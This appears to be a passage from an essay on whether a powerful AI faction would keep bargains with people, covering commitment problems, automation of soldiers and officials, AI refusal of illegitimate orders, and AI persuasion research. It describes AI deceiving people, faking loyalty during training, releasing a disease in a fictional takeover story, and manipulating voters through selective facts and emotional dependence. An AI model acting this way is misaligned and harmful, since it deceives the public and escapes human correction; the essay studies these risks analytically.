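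If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5. If they wait, the faction can give them everything this year, which is worth 1. But from next year it will offer only enough to stop them fighting, and fighting will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.5, or 0.5. In today's terms that is 0.45, so waiting gets them 1.45. They should therefore fight now, although both sides would do better with a permanent split that gave people 57 per cent. The faction can offer that split, but it can't convince people that it will keep to it.

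This problem can arise even when people understand the faction's aims perfectly and don't suspect it of secret greed, because they may still foresee that it will ask for more when it can. Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem. AI could bring such shifts, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems raise the risk that states will fight a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

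The same difficulty arises within countries. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, model a rich elite and a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some years. In a dangerous year, the elite can tax itself and share the money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes. If dangerous years are common, the poor may accept the money, because the elite will soon have to pay again. If such years are rare, the payments are worth too little to prevent a revolution, so the elite gives the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes in quiet years as well.

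Acemoglu and Robinson use this model to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, introduced a welfare state before it became a full democracy. Germany's labour movement was well organised and could threaten the elite often enough to make the elite's promises believable. In Britain, where workers were less organised, the elite extended the vote instead.

People facing a growing AI faction would be in a worse position than the British workers. Their power to threaten it might be greatest at the start and then disappear for good, so they would need something as lasting as the vote. But the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back, and a faction strong enough to ignore a rebellion could probably ignore an election too.

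Rulers sometimes protect people without giving up control. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), summarising work by that year's economics laureates, notes that rulers' promises of better economic institutions are often not credible, because they will later be tempted to break them. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, describes one solution. People are reluctant to invest if an elite can seize the results, so a self-interested elite may give more of them property rights. Extending these rights can help even people who do not get them, because it makes public goods more attractive to the elite. A faction that wanted people to build factories or spend years learning a trade might protect their property for the same reason, but it would have less reason to do so once it could build the factories itself.

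### Supporters who can depose a cheat

A leader's supporters face the commitment problem too, and they may be able to solve it together. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines leaders competing to rule an island. Each needs captains to fight for him, and his chance of winning follows Tullock's formula. The winner can collect the island's revenue without his captains' help until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to stop paying them.

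In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. The exponent is 1.5. Myerson compares leaders whose captains have different ways of responding if he cheats one of them:

| What happens when the leader cheats a captain | Largest rival force against which he can still recruit |
|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts him | About 12 captains |
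| All the captains refuse to fight for him next time | About 16 captains |
| The captains depose him at once | About 38 captains |

The threat of mass desertion adds surprisingly little to the credibility of a leader's promises. Against rivals with 30 captains, a leader who cheated everyone could keep the full revenue until the next challenge. That would be worth 360 to him, while keeping his promises would be worth at most 109. If his captains can depose him immediately, cheating gets him nothing, so they have a reason to believe him.

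In equilibrium, each leader has a court of 30 captains who can remove him and who receive about 83 per cent of the revenue. He would rather have absolute power after winning, but nobody would fight for him if they expected him to have it. Myerson acknowledges that tyrants such as Stalin have abused their own courtiers, and explains that an established tyrant can make his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together.

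Rivalry affects the credibility of promises as well as the value of support. Under Myerson's formula, a leader whose captains could desert him but not depose him could credibly promise rewards to at most 57 of them if challengers came every five years, and to at most 6 if they came once in a thousand years. A faction that expected to defeat its only rival for good would have almost nothing to fear from desertion, so its supporters would need the power to depose it in order to trust its promises.

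Supporters would also need to be hard to replace. Myerson points out that if an absolute leader could replace any captain at no cost, he would have no reason to pay any of them. A faction that could copy its software or build more robots might be able to replace its supporters at almost no cost. The size of its winning coalition would then matter less than whether the members could stop the faction from replacing them.

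### What could serve as a court for an AI faction

To act as a court, people would have to find out when the faction cheated one of them and be willing to respond together. A faction that negotiated privately with a million people could promise each something different, and none of them would know what it had promised the others. People could insist on public agreements, but they would still need a way to remove the faction or do it serious harm.

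The faction could leave people in control of something it needs. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Similarly, a faction that needed people's trust to survive its first years would have good reason to leave them in sole charge of the factories that made its chips. This would protect them only until the faction could build other factories, so they would have to be able to detect and stop the construction.

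A rival faction could give people only the power to switch sides, which would be of little use if the rival was losing. They might also switch too late, as they would if the faction they had supported broke its promises only after its victory was certain.

Other AI systems might be better placed to enforce a promise to people. A faction could consist of many systems that had to trust one another, much like Myerson's captains. He argues that courtiers can enforce rules that protect other people if they would react to a violation as if the leader had cheated one of them. AI systems might similarly take a broken promise to people as a warning about how the faction would treat its own members. But Myerson adds that a leader may be able to cheat people the court regards as alien without damaging his reputation at court. Whether AI systems would see people as alien is therefore an important part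 of the dispute about whether they would keep bargains with us.

### Would AI systems keep bargains with people?

Matthew Barnett has argued that AI systems with very different values from ours could still live with us by trading. A system that wanted only to make paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Barnett thinks this could suit the system better than trying to take over, since a plot might fail or leak, especially if it needed many allies.

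In the future Barnett sketches, people start with most of the world's capital and live comfortably on it while AI systems do more and more of the work. The systems respect human property partly because they have inherited our laws and customs. They also have a selfish reason to preserve the rule of law, since each system will become obsolete when better ones arrive and so has reason to oppose a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Barnett compares this to how societies generally leave old people's savings alone, even though the old could not defend them by force.

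This argument is most persuasive if there are many AI systems and no small group of them could seize control. Barnett says his conclusion is stronger in that case. A system in such a world would depend on others that could punish it for theft, so they would serve as Myerson's court. A single superhuman faction would have no such court outside itself, and two factions might not be enough to provide one.

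The argument from obsolescence also depends on AI systems treating people and outdated AI systems alike, though they could easily distinguish between the two. Colonial governments, for example, often protected settlers' property carefully while taking land from the people who already lived there. A faction that could keep improving itself also might not expect to become obsolete.

Some of Barnett's critics think an AI system would rather help other AI systems take over than help people stay in charge. People are bad at coordinating and often break their promises, so a future AI ruler might be more reliable about rewarding those who had helped it. Barnett asked why AI systems that could be trusted to reward their helpers could not also be trusted to trade with people. One answer is that AI systems might be able to check one another's intentions in ways that people cannot. An AI ruler might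 also expect to need other AI systems again.

Another objection is that peaceful and hostile systems would look alike at first. Both would keep their commitments while people could still punish them, so years of honest dealing would be weak evidence of what a system would do once in control. People would have to decide early whether to trust it, while refusing would still make a difference.

Even a faction that kept its word could leave people with little influence. In Barnett's scenario, people are rich but matter less and less to the economy and to politics. They might keep receiving what they had agreed to but have no power to negotiate a new agreement.

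### Deals at people's expense

Rival factions could agree not to bid for human support. In the first illustration, competition left each faction with 41.7 out of 100 and gave people 16.7. If the factions instead excluded people and divided the prize equally, each would get 50 and they would also avoid the losses of a war.

Politicians have made agreements of this kind. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Liberal prime minister Lord Palmerston and the Conservative leader Lord Derby colluded between 1859 and 1865 to keep the question of extending the vote out of the British parliament, even though each party could have tried to win over the people who lacked it.

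In 1867 Derby's government extended the vote, increasing the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Some historians think that Benjamin Disraeli, who led the reform in the House of Commons, hoped the new voters would reward the Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this. The reform increased the number of voters by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. Disraeli may still have been trying to win votes, but the reform also followed riots in Hyde Park the year before. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties had come to see reform as inevitable and wanted to pass it on their own terms. On this reading, the threat of unrest was the main reason for the reform, and party rivalry influenced its details.

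Whether AI factions could settle would depend partly on how arming changed their chances of winning. In Hirshleifer's version of Tullock's ratio formula, two unarmed sides cannot stay at peace, because either could raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 100 by arming very slightly. With the difference formula, a tiny force changes that chance only slightly. If k, which sets how strongly a difference in force affects the chance of winning, is 0.04 and the prize is 100, neither side gains by arming and each keeps 50. Factions in that position would have little reason to offer humans anything in return for their support.

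Like the gunslingers, factions that agreed to share power would each have to worry that the other would grow stronger and break the agreement. If they could not solve this commitment problem, they might go on competing for people's help, but people would then have the same trouble trusting either faction. If the factions did solve it, for example by inspecting each other's software, they could settle without people's help, and people might not be able to understand what the inspection had found.

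People would do best if they could trust a faction's promises but its rival could not. Few guarantees would have this effect, because a faction that could prove its honesty to people could probably prove it more easily to another AI system. Human control of a vital chip factory might be an exception. People could use that control to punish a faction that cheated them, but a cheated rival would have to rely on people to punish the faction for it.

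## Automation: replacing soldiers, officials and workers

People who control a vital chip factory can restrain a faction only while the factory can't run without them. Soldiers, police, officials and other workers can likewise restrain it only while they are needed, and sufficiently capable machines could replace them all.

### The case that AI makes people unnecessary

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. Even a dictator now needs many people's support, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one person from the start. It could do strikers' jobs during a coup, and its owner could later use it to replace his human allies.

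A plot that needs fewer people also has fewer who could reveal it. If each member of a conspiracy has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, a conspiracy of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while one of 10 has a 90 per cent chance. Forethought argues that nobody can secretly build a private army today because the work takes many people a long time, but that automated design and manufacturing could make it quick and easy to hide.

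In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need humans to carry out their orders, and most humans have limits on how cruel they are willing to be. AI enforcers might have no such limits. Rivalry between automated states would not necessarily help their subjects either because, as Amodei points out, several powers could each repress their own population even if none of them could defeat the others.

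*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a state could stop needing people without any coup. Governments give AI more and more of their work because rival states are doing so, AI is cheaper, and software does not take bribes or build up a following. People may like the results at first, since crime falls and public services improve. But a government that no longer needs their taxes or service has less to lose by taking away their rights.

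If a government had already automated its army and ministries, a superhuman faction would only have to take control of the software, instead of building an automated state itself. This would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the military's systems, because those systems might share the same security flaws.

### Soldiers

Soldiers can desert, change sides or refuse to fire. A machine that fully replaced them would have to cross rough ground, tell fighters from bystanders, decide when to shoot and keep itself working, all without human help.

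Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, uses ground robots on a large scale. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to defence ministry figures cited in *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). Few of the robots fight, and in one assault brigade combat makes up only 2 per cent of their tasks, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). They also often break down or come under fire. When a Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, six robots failed to reach him before a seventh brought him out.

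Some robots do fight. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites Ukrainian officers who say that one with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldier beside it, although it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. Russian drones stopped an attack by a larger group of robots, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* notes that clearing trenches and holding ground still require soldiers.

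People also steer most of these machines from a distance, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). The operator still makes the decisions, so he could refuse an order. He may be less likely to do so than a soldier on the scene, such as the guardsman at Berkeley who threw down his weapons in front of the students, because he is safer and further from the people he is shooting at. A ruler who let the robots make the decisions would not need the operator either. One Ukrainian official has rejected giving robots that control, according to Small Wars Journal, but a superhuman faction would have no reason to share his objection.

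War is also a harder test for robots than repression. Russian troops can jam radio links, lay mines and fly attack drones, but protesters seldom can, so a robot that would not survive a day at the front might still be able to clear a city square. A usurper also would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, provided they could keep other troops from intervening.

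### Police and informers

A ruler who wants to punish opponents and leave everyone else alone needs a great many reliable police officers and informers. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. But officers can look the other way or warn a suspect, and informers can lie.

AI could probably replace informers before it replaced the officers who make arrests. Amodei thinks a powerful system could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never openly said so. In the enforcement-cost model, such surveillance would greatly reduce the resources needed to compel each person, and so give the ruler less reason to treat people well.

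The best evidence that such technology works comes from a much cruder version of it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition in China, using government purchasing records and news reports of thousands of protests and other unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. People are more likely to protest in fine weather, but fine weather had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology reduced protest. It is hard to rule out, though, that these places were also better at other kinds of control.

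Facial recognition did not make protest impossible. In November 2022, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite the surveillance cameras. Police later traced some of them, partly through their phones. The government nevertheless dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns probably influenced the decision too. Police can use cameras to identify people who have already protested, but with software that could interpret private conversations, they could also identify people who were considering it.

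### Officials

Officials limit a government by being scarce as well as by obstructing orders. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI officials, a ruler could legally audit all of an opponent's tax returns and inspect every restaurant that had hosted an opposition meeting.

People who remained in their posts might find it harder to refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that if AI systems write and interpret the laws, the laws may become too complex for people to understand. An official who could not tell whether an order was lawful would have to ask the system that had issued it.

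The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much desk work AI can do alone. It consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis, for which clients had paid a total of $144,000. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for that model.

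Freelance projects are only a rough guide to government work, because a freelancer gets a clear brief, while a benefits officer may have an incomplete file and a claimant who is lying. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the best system in Anthropic's comparison scored 53.9 per cent. That would be a terrible record for a tax office that had to defend its decisions in court. A ruler that did not mind fining the wrong people could therefore replace its tax inspectors much sooner than a government that had to refund wrongful fines.

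Software cannot immediately replace an official's signature, however good its work. A bank may refuse to lend against a house until a human registrar has confirmed who owns it, because the bank expects the courts to require it. Officials could keep some bargaining power as long as other people cared about their signatures, but a registrar who signs two hundred documents a day without reading them has probably lost most of that power already.

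### Workers

Workers can threaten to strike, slow down or leave. That threat is weakening among people who work at computers about as fast as the Remote Labor Index is rising, but it remains much stronger among people who work with their hands.

Most industrial robots are fixed machines that repeat one task. China made 556,000 of them in 2025 and only 12,800 humanoid robots, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Those humanoids were about 90 per cent of the world's total, and the founder of a leading manufacturer said that in factories they were still only half as efficient as people. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. But many of the new robots do work that a ruler could do without. HumanoidMegaHub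 reports that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

Robots also struggle in places they do not know. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. That success rate is still too low for dangerous work, such as work near a live transformer. Companies are cautious even in warehouses, which are much tidier than homes. The logistics firm GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*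 (2026).

The share of work that machines can do is a poor measure of how much power the remaining workers have. If machines do nine of the ten jobs in a power station, the people who do the tenth can still shut it down. They may even be in a stronger bargaining position than before, much as the last human general could demand nearly as much as all ten had. But they would lose that position, and could hardly strike for higher wages, if robots became a cheap alternative. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production.

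If AI keeps improving faster at desk work than at physical work, a faction would stop needing lawyers, analysts and most civil servants but would still need electricians, mechanics and the people who maintain chip-making equipment. Human rulers have usually had to work harder to keep the support of generals and ministers than that of repair crews, but this faction's winning coalition might be the repair crews.

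### What oil states offer people they do not need

Both Forethought and *Gradual Disempowerment* compare an automated state to one funded by oil revenue. Oil states therefore give some indication of what rulers offer people they do not need to tax.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. Ross suggested three reasons. Rulers with oil money can tax little and spend freely, so fewer people demand a say in government. These rulers can also afford larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without the education and new kinds of jobs that have helped people elsewhere to organise.

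Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another is misleading, because oil states may have differed from the rest before they had any oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back as far as 1800 to compare each country before and after it came to depend on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries more authoritarian, and if anything, resources were associated with less authoritarianism.

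Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that treating this long period as a whole hid an important change. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil wealth made autocracies less likely to become democratic. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the findings. Oil does little for a ruler while someone else collects the money, but oil income that goes straight to an autocrat probably helps him stay in power. Oil does not turn every country into a dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

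Such rulers do not always neglect their people. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king tried to prevent unrest without sharing power. He announced some $130 billion in spending on things like housing and jobs, while his government banned demonstrations. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea were less generous, and many people there stayed poor through an enormous oil boom.

Being hard to replace or dangerous to anger seems to protect people more than being needed does. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which could manage without the labour of many of their own citizens much more easily than without foreign labour. Yet citizens get the generous benefits, while foreign workers can be sent home soon after they cause trouble, and others are always willing to take their jobs.

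An oil state is only partly independent of its people. It still needs human soldiers, engineers and police, and a revolt can overthrow its rulers. The Saudi king's $130 billion makes sense as a response to that danger, and he might not have spent the money if machines had kept order for him.

### Could a faction do without people from the start?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest case for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that human industry is far from the limits of physics. Living cells already copy themselves using sunlight and common materials, so tiny self-copying factories are possible. An AI that understood biology well enough could design its own, and would then not need our power stations, mines or repair crews. People may not be able to see exactly how it would do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect that when facing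 a much more intelligent opponent.

An AI could also begin without a body. It could earn or steal money online and pay people to do what it could not yet do itself. Amodei, who is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, similarly argues that an AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met.

An AI would depend on ordinary industry until it could build a biological factory that copies itself and can be controlled. AI has made progress in biology, and Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing new proteins to bind to a target. But designing such a protein is far easier than building such a factory. That would probably take many experiments, and thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. In the meantime, someone would have to keep the electricity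 on, and new chip plants take years to build and need parts and chemicals from all over the world.

Robots could take over this work, but there are very few of them. Counterpoint Research expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Starting from 50,000, they would have made about a billion by the end of 2033 if output quadrupled every year, or by the end of 2040 if it doubled. A faction might manage with far fewer, since it would not have to supply human consumers and could use machines of other shapes. It could also improve the robots' software quickly. In Anthropic's tests on simulated robots, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the previous version, but better software would not increase the supply of motors.

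So a faction would probably need people for some time, unless it solved the biology first. It is very hard to say whether that means many years or only a few.

A faction can need people's work without needing their consent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main story, an AI called Sable relies on humans at first. It pays some, deceives others, and releases a disease that leaves survivors dependent on AI for treatment and on robots to fill the gaps in the workforce. Hardly anyone helping it knows what they are helping. The electricians in this story have as much power to stop the AI as they ever will, but they do not know there is anything to refuse. A long transition therefore gives people bargaining power only if they find out about the faction while it still depends on them.

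### AI systems that refuse

If machines are going to do the work of soldiers and officials, one response is to have the machines refuse bad orders too. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, propose this for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic tries to train into it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. ("Illegitimate" here is a moral judgement. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts or elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.)

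Against a human usurper, this could work much like a mutiny. If a president told military robots to surround parliament, they would stay where they were. He could try to retrain them, but this would take time and might need help from engineers or from other AI systems that would also refuse.

It is harder to decide what the robots should do when the case is less clear. Forethought, which recommends similar rules, asks how an AI system should behave in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about the law. A leader could use AI advisers to write orders that looked lawful. Generals may also be reluctant to buy weapons that might reject an order as illegal in the middle of a battle.

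The proposal offers much less protection against a misaligned AI. Soldiers can restrain a general because their consciences are separate from his. If the AI systems doing the soldiers' work are copies of the system giving the orders, they will probably share its aims and have no reason to refuse. The conspiracy of 500 people was almost certain to leak because each of them made a separate choice. Five hundred copies of one AI might all make the same choice, and then they would be no more likely to reveal the plot than a single copy.

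Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that a Claude model could turn out to have harmful values, which is one reason they give human oversight such high priority. Claude may decline to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it is not supposed to stop the appropriate people from correcting it or shutting it down. This would be a valuable safeguard if a model had bad values but still accepted correction. A model whose training had failed more completely might not accept it.

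AI systems from other developers could still refuse to help a misaligned one. Forethought recommends that governments use several independent developers for military AI, so that no single set of hidden loyalties controls all of it. An AI faction would then be in something like the position of a human usurper who cannot count on his guards. This works only if the other systems do not have the same fault, and they are more likely to have it if developers train them in similar ways or use one company's AI to help build another's.

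A human usurper could also bring a faction of misaligned AI systems to power by mistake. Forethought describes how someone might seize power in a coup using AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, then lose it to them. Training those systems to refuse to help usurpers might not prevent this, because a system that could fake loyalty could also pretend during training that it would refuse.

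## Manipulation: producing consent instead of earning it

A faction that needed people's work, and could not yet replace them with machines, might try to change what they wanted. If it could easily make them willing to work, it would get most of the benefits of consent without having to treat them well.

### Four ways to win a vote

Suppose a faction wants a town to vote to let it run the local power grid, and argues that this would halve the number of blackouts. If the claim is true, and residents can check it and hear objections, those who vote yes have a good reason, and their agreement is ordinary consent.

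The faction could also deceive residents, for example by forging an engineer's report that the grid is about to fail. They would then vote yes to avoid a danger that does not exist.

The faction could control what residents hear. Its chatbots and news service might make only true claims about blackouts, so a resident who checked them would find no mistakes, but never mention that the next town handed over its grid and could not get it back. Residents with doubts might also never learn how many of their neighbours shared them, so even those the faction had failed to convince might go along.

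Finally, the faction could make people emotionally dependent. Imagine a widower who talks every evening to a chatbot that the faction runs. If the chatbot tells him it may have to leave if the vote fails, he may vote yes without having any opinion about the grid. He may not believe anything false, but he does not want to lose a friend. (This is close to coercion in Hurd's sense, since refusing would leave him worse off than before.)

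### What a short conversation can do

Most experiments on AI persuasion have tested argument, with some deception mixed in. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

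The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to give plenty of facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6 points. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve replies would change a participant's mind most, and sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, and made one small model at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

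Other changes mattered less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than half a point, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is still disputed, since *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars think tailoring works. In the Science experiments, the models had, at most, participants' opinions and a few facts such as age and party. A chatbot that someone had used for years would have much more information about them.

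Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most effective methods could move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. But about 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. David Rand, a senior member of the team, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

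The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. A faction that knew more than today's models might therefore persuade people just as well without lying. It could still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention.

Lin and colleagues published similar experiments in Nature in the same month, December 2025, but they tested opinions about candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the team recruited more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and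 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. Chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive.

About one voter in ten in Canada and Poland said they had switched to the candidate the chatbot supported, but only one in 25 in the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review. Americans probably had firmer opinions of their two candidates, who were both famous. These figures measure what people said they intended to do, not how they voted. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them more wary.

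The effects partly faded. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained in the Science experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third remained in the American election experiment.

### Expert rivals and real signatures

Human rulers have always employed skilled persuaders, so a faction would gain more from its own persuasiveness if it exceeded theirs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

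Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap, but they matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it produced almost 300 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage thus came mostly from the amount of information it could give, which helps a faction only with people who will read it.

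Participants whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were also hardly any more likely to feel that it had lied to them. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A ruler usually cares more about what people do than about what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change what people do, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and give their name and email address. A conversation with an AI model made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

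The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI was therefore better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning opponents into activists. A faction might benefit from concentrating on a friendly minority, especially if that minority included people the faction could not replace.

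Signing a petition takes only a minute or two and is a much smaller commitment than working or fighting for a ruler. Giving money is a slightly bigger commitment than signing. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI also competed with professional fundraisers to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average. But when the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. A faction that relied on this kind of persuasion to collect taxes might have to persuade people again every year.

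### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Laboratory conversations reveal little about what happens when a government controls what a whole country hears, but radio offers some evidence. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with strong and weak radio signals between 1928 and 1938. German radio avoided politics until 1929, when the elected government introduced pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. The Nazis took over the stations when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

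Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it. The researchers estimated that without it, the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2. In March 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio accounted for about 2.9 points of the party's 43.9 per cent. That is a small share, but without it the Nazis and their nationalist allies might not have won a majority. By then the Nazis were also using force, arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

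The researchers also examined radio's effects once the dictatorship was secure. They looked at deportations of Jews before 1942, many of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and at antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. Radio increased both in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced both in places with little such history. The researchers measured that history by medieval pogroms and, separately, by votes for extreme nationalists in 1924.

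Propaganda can change people's minds, or it can signal to people who already hate their neighbours that nobody will punish them for acting on it. Such a signal would not make anyone less willing to denounce a Jewish neighbour, so Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from changed minds, including some that turned against the regime. Fourteenth-century pogroms are a very indirect measure of opinion in the 1930s, but the 1924 vote is a much closer one.

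Rwanda's radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) tested whether more people joined in where they could hear the station. Rwanda's hills block radio signals haphazardly, so otherwise similar villages had very different reception. The paper measured participation by the number of people prosecuted afterwards, and attributed about 10 per cent of it, or 51,000 people, to the station.

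Much of this effect was indirect, rather than the result of persuading listeners one by one. The station's influence on militias spread between villages, which accounted for some 16,000 additional militia members and accomplices, compared with 6,000 from direct exposure. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that RTLM won over a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person. The station also made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. So the broadcasts changed what people could expect to gain or suffer, as well as what they believed.

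The political scientist Scott Straus argued that such messages mattered only in "a broader context of violence", according to Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is compatible with this, because all the villages he studied were in a country where soldiers and militias were already killing people. He also measured where people could receive the station, not who listened. By his figures, about nine tenths of the participation would have happened without the station.

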